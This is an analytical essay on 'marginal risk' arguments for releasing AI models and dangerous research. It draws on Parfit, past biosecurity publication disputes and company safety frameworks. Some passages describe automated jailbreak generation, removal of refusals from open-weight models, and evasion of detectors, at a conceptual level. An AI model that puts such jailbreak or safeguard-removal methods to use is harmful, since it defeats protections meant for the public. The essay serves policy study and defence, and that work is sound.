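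But Parfit limited the group that causes a harm to the smallest group whose members would have prevented it by all acting differently. In one of his cases, X gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it works. Both belong to the group, because the man would still have died if just one of them had acted differently. In another case, Y kills the poisoned man only because doing so saves somebody else's life, and would not have killed him if X hadn't poisoned him. Parfit held that X alone is responsible in this case and that Y does the right thing.

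The difference matters for a developer that points to a rival's earlier release. If it would have released its model anyway, it resembles Y in the first case and shares the responsibility. It has a much better defence if it would have held back had the rival not released first, and its model does real good. But two developers cannot both use this defence by pointing at each other. If each would have held back after a credible promise from the other, either could have prevented the harm by making that promise.

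Parfit's Harmless Torturers are closer to baseline drift. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases a thousand victims' pain by too little to notice. Together they cause severe pain, and Parfit considered each of them just as guilty as if he had tortured one victim by himself. His Single Torturer is a harder case. The victims already have fairly severe pain from natural causes, and a man acting alone presses his button once, again with no noticeable effect. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew that many people disagreed because the man doesn't belong to a group that together causes noticeable pain. They might also excuse a developer that added a tiny amount to a risk with purely natural causes. But in baseline drift, much of the existing risk comes from other developers' releases, and some may come from the developer's own.

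Kagan (2011) describes a further puzzle, in which the result is bad if enough people act the same way, but each person's act seems to make no difference, whatever the others do. The two interchangeable models don't fit, because either one does the full damage if it is the only one released.

Small probabilities accumulate just as small harms do. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each reactor has 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, then 100 such reactors would have a catastrophe about every ten days.

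### What marginal reasoning gets right

Parfit also offers support for the other side. In his First Rescue Mission, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth can join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If credit were divided equally, the fifth rescuer would get credit for 20 lives by joining and only ten by going elsewhere, but joining would let ten people die needlessly. The fifth rescuer's choice should be judged by the difference it makes. Holding back a model can be just as wasteful as joining the four if equivalent models will come out whatever one developer does.

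Withholding a model also means losing its benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions benefits to defenders who run a model on their own systems, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and researchers who need access to a model's internals. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions should be a last resort and need confident evidence. Uncertain rules are harder on developers of open models, who can't control what users do later. A fixed limit on total risk might block a useful model that adds no risk, without undoing the earlier releases that brought the total to that limit.

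Defences improve too. Bengio and colleagues noted that a more resilient society could keep the added risk low even as models become more capable. If each release raises the risk by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5% before the next one, the total is about 2.5% lower after ten rounds. If they cut it by only 3% each time, the total is 20% higher. Risk therefore accumulates when defenders fail to keep pace, and in the spring of 2026 fixes for software flaws lagged far behind their discovery.

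The defence works best when a decision influences nobody else and won't come up again. Leading AI developers are rarely in that position. Parfit observed that when the parties are few, as with nations or business corporations, what one does may change what the others do. *marginal risk is bs* puts the number of frontier developers at three to ten, depending on how one counts. They watch one another closely, and each will have to decide again with its next model. A small developer that releases a modest model among dozens of others has a better claim that its restraint would change nothing.

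### Ceilings, frozen dates and agreements

The most direct fix is a ceiling on total risk. If the ceiling were 50% above the starting level and each release raised risk by 5%, the first eight releases would pass and the ninth would not. Developers would then have a reason to rush to release before the ceiling was reached, so somebody would have to decide in advance how to divide the allowed increase among them. Separate limits for each company would not keep total risk under the same ceiling. If ten companies could each add 50% of the original risk, the total could reach six times the starting level.

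Someone also has to measure the total in a common unit. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the unit for misuse, so that outsiders can compare companies and regulators can eventually enforce a limit. They would use test scores to estimate the numbers in a risk model, but those scores are often missing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all their testing criteria, and most met none.

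Closed models don't solve the problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 developers had shown that its planned safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its own stated tolerance. Without that evidence, a regulator could set a ceiling too high to matter or learn only afterwards that developers had exceeded it.

A frozen baseline is easier to set up. Developers compare every model with the world at one fixed date or without modern AI, so the tenth release in the fraud example shows an increase of 63% rather than 5%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023 technology as a possible baseline. It notes that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state it clearly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise measures added risk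 against a world without language models.

The world of 2023 gets harder to recreate each year. Researchers already struggle to keep AI out of control groups, and an attacker who learned a skill from an older model would still have it during the trial. Defences also change, so a model that would have done serious harm in 2023 may do less now. A frozen baseline also can't show what a particular decision would change. Releasing an exact copy of the tenth model would add nothing, but the copy would still show an increase of 63%.

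For this reason, developers should compare each release with both a fixed-date baseline and today's models, and report both results. The first comparison shows how much the risk has grown since that date, and the second shows how much this release would add. OpenAI made only the second comparison for gpt-oss, using models already released, and the Centre for Future Generations called that baseline a moving target. OpenAI also judged gpt-oss against the "High" level in its published Preparedness Framework, but did not share the exact thresholds it used for biology. Neither comparison determines how much risk is acceptable, so developers who use a fixed baseline still need a ceiling or some other rule for when to stop.

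Regulators could also judge releases as a group, for example by asking each year what all the new models together would add. This suits harms that no developer causes alone, and it can catch models that are more dangerous in combination. It requires one body with access to every important model, including those of companies in rival countries. The body would have to act before release, since nobody can recall published weights. It would also need a rule for deciding which models to stop, because a finding that ten planned models would together add 63% doesn't settle that.

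Agreements among developers address the excuse that "someone else will", which stops being true if everyone else promises not to and keeps the promise. How many developers have to join depends on the kind of harm. If ten developers each add 5% and half of them withdraw, the increase falls from 63% to 28%, so a partial agreement does a lot of good. With three developers who could each cause the same disaster, as in the forum example, two withdrawals reduce the risk only from 89.3% to 72%. Most of the benefit comes when the last developer joins, but that developer also has the most to gain commercially from staying out.

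Members of an agreement would need to be able to check one another's models and safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably from outside, since rivals keep some safeguards confidential and public test results may be incomplete or exaggerated. They also warn that if one company abandons a common standard, the others could quickly lower theirs in response. An agreement therefore needs a way to respond to a member that breaks it without the other members breaking it too.

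## Decisions to publish research

Well before AI researchers did, biologists argued about whether attackers already had a dangerous method. Three of their disputes are old enough for readers to compare what people said at the time with what happened later.

### The 1918 influenza virus

In October 2005, a team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 million people. Another team published the last of the virus's gene sequences the same week. Fauci and Gerberding (2005), who headed the national institute for infectious diseases and the CDC, defended both papers in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They wrote that the techniques were not new and that anyone with "the will and means" could already use them.

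That was true of the techniques, but the complete gene sequence was new, as the two officials said. An attacker who knew the techniques would still have needed the sequence, so the wide availability of the techniques was a reason for more concern about publishing it. Richard Ebright, a bacteriologist at Rutgers University, objected that the CDC team had shown others how to build "perhaps the most effective bioweapons agent now known", according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005).

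The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, unanimously supported publication. But the board saw the papers only because the health secretary insisted at the last minute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* reports that the editor of *Science* said the journal could and would have published the papers whatever the board decided, because government policy restricted only classified research.

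The means of making the virus have since become much easier to get. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate about a test of how well companies control access to the virus. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered pieces of its DNA under a false name from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the order. The sequence is the same as in 2005 and nobody can withdraw it, but the rest of the work has become easier. The $5 tool likewise became more dangerous when the strong model arrived.

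This doesn't prove that publishing was a mistake. Esvelt does not know whether the virus would cause a pandemic today, and the research gave scientists genetic changes to watch for in H5N1, a bird flu that was then killing people in Asia. He objects to who made the decision, and would be considerably more confident in it if an independent board had made it.

### H5N1 and the failure of redaction

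The next dispute was over H5N1, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. In 2011, a Dutch team and an American team submitted papers on altered versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the NSABB had no power to block the papers, but it recommended that the journals leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it recommended publishing both papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

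Critics of redaction had pointed to research already in print, including the 1918 papers, which the board had approved in 2005. Those papers were now part of the baseline for judging the next virus.

The board gave a different reason for changing its mind. A majority concluded that the data were "not immediately enabling" (NSABB, 2012), meaning that the revised papers did not appear to make misuse possible in the near term. If that was right, the papers would have been safe to publish even without similar work already in print.

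The difficulty of redaction also contributed. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that the board "couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for passing the missing details to the scientists who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. In *A system for redacted papers*, Steinbruner had asked who would decide which people could see the details and who would keep the details from spreading further. He wanted the World Health Organization (WHO) to do it. Without such a system, the board had to choose between full publication and keeping useful information from public health researchers.

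In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argue that the dispute neglected the empirical question of whether anyone could repeat the experiments from a paper alone. They describe unrelated laboratory work in which an expert produced 2,000 successful results while a colleague beside her, using the same materials, produced 20. The board interviewed the H5N1 papers' lead authors but not the people who had done the laboratory work, so it learned how hard the experiments were only after making its first recommendation.

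They also cite drug companies that failed to reproduce most of the cancer studies they tried. That is weaker evidence, since some of those studies may have been wrong. The protection that comes from papers leaving out practical advice may also not last if AI models learn to give that advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to do.

Within weeks of the board's reversal, the US government adopted a policy for reviewing such research at the funding stage, when officials can still change or refuse an experiment. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research applied a kind of marginal reasoning by allowing funding only if the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Defenders may need to prepare for a virus that nature might produce anyway, but creating one that would otherwise never exist adds risk and little protection. Epstein criticises the broader policy of May 2024 for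 lacking this principle and for covering only government-funded work.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 three researchers published a paper describing how they built horsepox, a virus that does not infect people, from manufactured DNA. The same approach could be used to make its relative smallpox, which the world eradicated by 1980 and which officially survives in only two laboratories.

Two of the researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), defended the paper in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They argued that talented scientists could already extract the knowledge from published work, and that the job still took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. This defence leaves out people with enough skill to follow the method but not to work it out themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe think such people gain most from a publication.

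*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) quotes a synthetic biologist, who advised the WHO on smallpox research, as saying that the horsepox paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Inglesby acknowledges that other virologists did not consider the work a major technical advance. Both views may be right, since a paper can save a skilled outsider months of work without surprising a specialist.

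The researchers hoped that horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine, but they could also have pursued this without building the virus, because the CDC has said it would have shared its own strain. Noyce and Evans mention that building the virus also gave them commercial freedom, which the CDC's strain might not have done. Inglesby rejects the argument that the work was valuable because it proved the virus could be built, since that would justify creating any new danger to show that it exists.

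Esvelt took a third view in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018). He accepted that people in the field already knew of the possibility, but argued that most others would not have made the connection to dangerous viruses until news articles explained it. The publicity therefore told more people about a substitute route that already existed. He suggested that the researchers could have published the vaccine results without mentioning where the virus came from.

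Later evidence has weakened one of the reassurances. Noyce and Evans wrote that DNA companies screened orders for dangerous sequences and that "this process works well", although they noted that the price of manufactured genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. In Esvelt's later test, 36 of 38 companies filled an order they should have questioned. The test concerned influenza, and companies may be stricter about smallpox, but the result still makes screening a poor reason to consider a publication safe.

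### Nine months with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. It released a second version in May, a third in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

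According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used the time to arrange for four academic institutions to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting the model's text. It also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. A few people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was building tools to do so. OpenAI attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to news coverage of the original announcement. Publicity about the danger therefore seems to have attracted the wrong people, as Esvelt thought it had with horsepox.

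The monitoring mainly covered amateurs. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

Meanwhile, other people copied it. Two master's students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a copy and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

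OpenAI's lead time was therefore about six months rather than nine. The last three months of waiting made little difference to anyone who could find and run the Brown model. OpenAI had not known beforehand whether or how soon others would build a similar model, and it could find out little about their progress because researchers usually keep unpublished work to themselves. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI laboratories set up ways to tell one another about such work.

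The fear now looks exaggerated for GPT-2 itself. Its largest version had little more than 1% as many weights as the larger gpt-oss model, and it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing template messages. But critics who said at the time that its text was too hard to direct were judging only one model, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that other researchers soon began to fix this weakness. They recommend judging the family of models and methods that a paper is likely to lead to, which is hard but would have given a more useful forecast in 2019.

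### Telling the companies first

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) presented an automated way of finding text that makes chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues published the work in full, reasoning that the techniques were straightforward, similar ones had appeared before, and any dedicated team would eventually find them. They also argued that the added harm was "small for the time being" because people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand, but they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

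The comparison with handwritten jailbreaks holds for someone who wants one harmful answer, but it is weaker for someone who needs a new jailbreak every time a company blocks the last one, because software can keep producing them without a person devising each one. The claim about dedicated teams doesn't cover people outside such teams.

Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing and expected the examples in the paper to stop working, but they did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. In software security, a company that is warned early usually has time to remove the flaw. In this case, companies had time to block some known examples, but the method for making more became public.

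Their caution about a fix was justified, since jailbreaks still often worked two years later. But companies have improved the outer defences of some closed models, including the protected Claude models that resisted Fasano and colleagues' techniques in 2026. Research like this may have contributed to that progress, although nobody has shown how much. The attacks also helped Arditi and colleagues study how refusal works inside a model.

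### When there is no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge such cases by comparing what attackers and defenders would each do with a publication.

How much publishing research helps attackers depends first on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. It also depends on whether they read and understand research, and on how much else they need before they can use it. Defensive work can help them too, since someone who knows how a detector works can design attacks that evade it.

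Defenders gain little from a warning about a problem they already know about. If the warning is new, its value depends on how many more people will work on the problem because of it, whether a solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

Publishing software flaws does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw on their own. Publication did less well in 2003, when a computer security researcher revealed a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building. The only full remedy was to replace the systems, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing instructions for enriching uranium would be worse still, because they help a country make a bomb but do almost nothing to help its neighbours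 survive one.

Many AI misuses are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can remove without making telephones less useful. Detection can help, but checking every call would require surveillance and a lot of computing, and it would produce false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a freely available detector.

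Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against adopting computer security's norm of full disclosure. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publication would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

Their distinction sorts AI cases fairly well. A company that runs a closed model can add a filter for everyone at once, so warning it about a jailbreak is worthwhile. A developer can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a way to remove the model's refusals leads at best to stronger safeguards in later models. Even software is no longer such a clear case for disclosure, because attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit before users install it, as Epoch AI showed with Firefox.

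### Should interpretability researchers publish?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope to use it to check, for instance, whether a model has learned to deceive people. In 2023 some of them worried less about criminals using their results than about AI companies using the results to build more powerful models before anyone knew how to control them.

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn argued that interpretability research mostly favours defenders. He reasoned that a good tool would help safety immediately, because people could use it to find a dangerous model and turn it off, while making a model more capable would take further work. Companies can also improve models by trial and error, without understanding them, but he doubted that anyone could ensure a model was safe that way. He made an exception for narrow findings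 that show how to improve a model but show little about what it is doing.

In April 2023 Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that whether to publish interpretability research depends on the individual result. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first showing a small, trusted group any result that could make models much more capable. They knew of very few capability gains that had depended on interpretability, but warned that this might only mean the field was not yet good enough to help anyone. They also thought a few publications would account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether a major one is safe.

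Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, wanted to keep the option of doing interpretability research in secret. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he still supported the research and guessed that it was not yet close to making models much more capable. But he expected it to do so before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would then have to work in private. He favoured a network across organisations whose members shared results freely with each other and promised not to use them to advance capabilities, but he thought it more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

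One reader replied that secrecy would do more harm than Soares allowed, because interpretability partly involves building tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use, criticise and change them. This reader thought it would be better for models to arrive six months sooner if nearly everyone could look inside them. Another predicted that secrecy would slow down only the people who worried about safety, leaving the most capable systems to those who didn't. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that what researchers worked on mattered more than whether they published it. He thought most work that would directly do harm if published was probably not worth doing, and that beginners worried far too much about such harm.

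Part of the disagreement was over whether to count the effect of one person or of the whole field. One participant doubted that even a well-known writer on AI had accounted for 0.1% of the progress in capabilities. Another replied that almost no individual does, but that norms followed by a whole field might change the pace by about 10%. Both could be right, and the small effect of one person is not an argument against a norm. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to consider the rule for the whole field.

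Neither side paid much attention to misuse, which became the best-documented side effect. Hobbhahn and Chan regarded other possible harms as much less relevant than faster progress in capabilities. A year later, Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusals, and other people used it to make thousands of uncensored models. Researchers learned something from the finding about how models work, and the modified models were no more capable than before. Reviewers who considered only whether the finding would speed up AI progress would have approved its publication.

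### The most optimistic group decides

When several groups have the same result, any of them can publish it. Suppose that publication would do 10 units more harm than good, and that five groups estimate the net effect at −25, −18, −12, −4 and +9. These estimates average −10, which is correct, but the fifth group publishes because its own estimate is positive, and the other four can't prevent it.

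Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even among well-meaning groups if they make honest errors and each can act alone. If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publication is good, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty. If five groups decided by majority vote instead, the chance of a mistaken publication would be about 1%.

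Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, but that could not stop the Brown students from publishing theirs. Similarly, several journals may refuse a risky paper, but as Inglesby noted in the horsepox dispute, only one has to accept it for it to be published.

The curse also affects the argument that someone else will publish anyway. With many groups, this may well be true, but it can be true because one of them is likely to make the mistake of publishing, and a researcher who acts on the argument may be the one who makes it.

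Other groups' silence about a result can be evidence against publishing it. Suppose publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five groups independently judges correctly 90% of the time. If the other four have studied the result and decided against publishing, and only yours is in favour, the odds are 729 to 1 that publication is bad. Real judgements are less independent, and other groups may be silent because they haven't found the result or are still writing it up. So it is worth asking them, as Leahy did, before treating their silence as permission or a warning.

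Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group would decide. If five groups each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a beneficial paper 41% of the time.

### Between publishing and silence

Delaying publication is useful if defenders have work to finish and attackers are unlikely to get the same ability before they finish it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview met the first condition, since Anthropic's partners had software to repair. OpenAI's goal in delaying the full release of GPT-2 was vaguer, because part of it was to let society get used to machine-written text. A researcher who proposes a delay should say what will be done in that time and what would end the delay early.

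Staged release delays publication in several steps, so that developers can learn from a weaker version before publishing a stronger one. It depends on keeping the later versions secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and how the weights leaked 12 days later.

Sharing with selected people has the same weakness, which grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 40% with fifty. Whoever chooses the recipients can also favour friendly ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after reporting something unflattering. Solaiman and colleagues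 found that each of OpenAI's agreements took a long time to negotiate, and suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. These arrangements would provide some of what the H5N1 board lacked in 2012.

Publishing findings while withholding code, weights or training data keeps the science open and makes misuse more work for unskilled people. The history of refusal removal suggests that this extra work can deter some of them, since the number of people making uncensored models rose sharply once an easy program was available. But the researchers who discovered the technique didn't write that program, so withholding their own code would only have delayed it. Withholding materials also makes the findings harder for other scientists to check.

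Some risks are easier to deal with before there is anything to publish. Esvelt suggested that experts with no stake in the most dangerous virus experiments review the plans confidentially, so that they could propose a safer way to get the same benefit. In the horsepox case, a reviewer might have known that the CDC had a strain it could share. An AI laboratory could review plans for an attack method in the same way, for example by asking whether a test on a deliberately weakened model would answer the research question.

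### What an ethics statement should contain

Most of the statements discussed so far mention a substitute route without measuring it. A sound statement would give readers enough to check the comparison:

1. The likely misusers, their skills and what they would do with the result.
2. The best route each of them has now, with its cost, success rate and required skill, tested on current models.
3. What the paper, code, data and weights would each add, and whether any of them would make another tool more useful.
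4. Who can defend against the misuse, whether a fix exists and how long it would take to reach the people who need it.
5. The benefits that existing methods do not already provide.
6. The options considered, the decision, and who reviewed it apart from the authors.
7. What would change the conclusion, such as a more capable model or a safeguard that defeats the older route.

The second and third items might read as follows for a steering method that also weakens refusals (the numbers are invented): "On the two open-weight models we tested, a programmer with no machine-learning experience removed refusals by fine-tuning in six hours for $40. The same person needed 20 minutes and $2 with our code, and failed with the paper alone." This tells a reader that the code saves an inexperienced attacker nearly six hours, and that the paper might be safe to publish without it. The statement "Fine-tuning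 can already do this" would also be true, but it would leave out both points.

One programmer is a small sample, but few research groups can afford a proper uplift trial. They can at least time the older method themselves and state that they are experts. When they have no measurement, they should call the substitute route an assumption. Otherwise, later work may cite it as a finding, as Winninger's 2026 impact statement did with the reasoning from 2024.

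Authors can't withdraw a paper when the conditions in the seventh item change. They can still stop maintaining the code, warn developers whose newer models are affected, and repeat the comparison before publishing an improved version.

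## Company policies and laws

The largest AI developers have written policies on severe risks, and some governments have issued laws or guidance. Most of these rules compare a new model with older technology, a competitor's current model or a model already judged safe. The choice of comparison can determine whether a company may release a model.

### Uplift over what?

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta (2025) reserved its highest risk rating, Critical, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as small groups with little skill mastering complex chemical or biological work. Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". It would stop developing a Critical model if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model that provided significant uplift without making any scenario possible was rated High, and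 Meta would not release it unless it could reduce the risk.

The word "uniquely" made the Critical rating hard to reach. If two companies each have a model that would make the same attack possible, neither model does so uniquely, and each company can cite the other's model to avoid the rating. The High rating didn't fully solve this problem, because Meta described uplift studies as comparisons with people who had only existing resources. Those resources included existing AI models, so each model release raised the baseline.

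Meta replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 7, 2026. Under the new framework, a model gets a High rating if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being "a material factor" in the outcome. Two companies' models can both be material factors, so neither company can use the other's as an excuse. Meta also changed the baseline to whether people could cause the same outcome "without access to general-purpose AI", so a threat stays within the policy even if an earlier AI model has made it possible.

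When Meta adopted the stricter test, it also softened the consequence of a High rating, replacing the instruction "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". This change may make little difference for open-weight models, because Meta says it will assume that attackers can train a downloaded model further, and few known safeguards survive this. The new glossary also keeps the old baseline, under which people in the control group of an uplift study may use existing AI models. Such a study could therefore find almost no uplift from a model that counts as a material factor under the main test.

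Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, a new model can't seem harmless just because other chatbots already offer the same help. The High level for hacking has no fixed date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI doesn't specify when the bottlenecks have to exist. If "existing" means on the day of the assessment, a model could stay below High because GLM-5.3 had already removed the same bottleneck.

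Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) sets a threshold for weapons unlike any known ones. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of a leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes GPT-4, so it is slightly more permissive than OpenAI's. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model would "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, but gives no baseline date.

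Google DeepMind also defines danger as uplift. The test in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework is whether helping attackers with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This test is closer to marginal risk than to marginal uplift because it concerns expected harm and not just ability.

### One release, two answers

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. In a hypothetical trial, novices complete a biology task linked to a known threat 4% of the time with the tools of 2021, 30% with an existing open-weight model, and 31% with the new model.

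Under Meta's 2025 policy, the existing open-weight model was part of the baseline. The new model adds 1 percentage point, and anyone able to carry out the attack with it could almost certainly do so without it. Meta would probably have rated the model Moderate and released it.

OpenAI's policy uses a 2021 baseline, so the new model adds 27 points. If OpenAI considers this meaningful help that enables novices to create the threat, the model counts as High and needs strong safeguards before release, which would be very hard for OpenAI to provide for open weights.

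Both companies would have applied their rules correctly. Meta's old rule allowed baseline drift, while OpenAI's could block a near-copy of something anyone can download. Meta's 2026 policy would probably give the same result as OpenAI's here, because its baseline excludes general-purpose AI.

### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI brings current competitors back into the comparison at a later stage. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Among other factors, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold.

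OpenAI also has a separate clause, headed "Marginal risk", for the case where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. An attacker whom ChatGPT refuses could simply use the other model. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it

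1. rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this,
2. judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
3. publicly acknowledges the change, and
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The fourth condition is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety", but it only requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful requests and a competitor's stopped 20%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 25% and still be more protective. If several companies had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

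The second condition is therefore the main constraint on weakening safeguards. It would be easy to meet if every attacker already used the competitor's model, but weaker safeguards on ChatGPT would help those who didn't. OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase, and it decides for itself whether there would be one. It also doesn't promise to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves its own.

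The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), although OpenAI had stressed the conditions in its announcement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. It would have to acknowledge any use publicly, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used the clause. It may have had grounds to do so in 2026, when Chinese companies published strong hacking models whose safeguards users could remove, but it tightened its own safeguards instead. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and would need stronger safeguards.

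The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels the framework had treated as hypothetical. OpenAI had also paused some training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November the company published safeguards for three stages, from research to public release, including training models without an internet connection and being able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

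Anthropic made a larger change because of competitors. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". A footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

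Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose influence and the chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also promised to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

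The two companies' rules differ most when neither can tell how strong its competitors' safeguards are, which may be common. Williams and colleagues doubted that companies can reliably check one another's safeguards from outside. OpenAI has to keep its own requirements if it cannot confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weak, whereas Anthropic's promise to follow the stricter recommendations doesn't apply unless Anthropic can confirm that its competitors' safeguards are strong.

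Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause shows that a company can act on its own before its competitors agree to do the same. It doesn't refute the collective action argument, because a company that holds back releases but continues its research gives up less than one that stops training.

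Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports assess overall and marginal risk. Anthropic could therefore report that its own models add little to an overall risk it considers unacceptable.

### Laws and official guidance

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, judged open model weights by the risk they add. It concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for powerful dual-use models "at this time". It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

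The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, quotes the NTIA's reason for using marginal risk. The agency wanted to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than those for alternatives with similar benefits and risks. Its approach put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions "at this time" or to rule them out for the future, and it set no date for reviewing this provisional conclusion.

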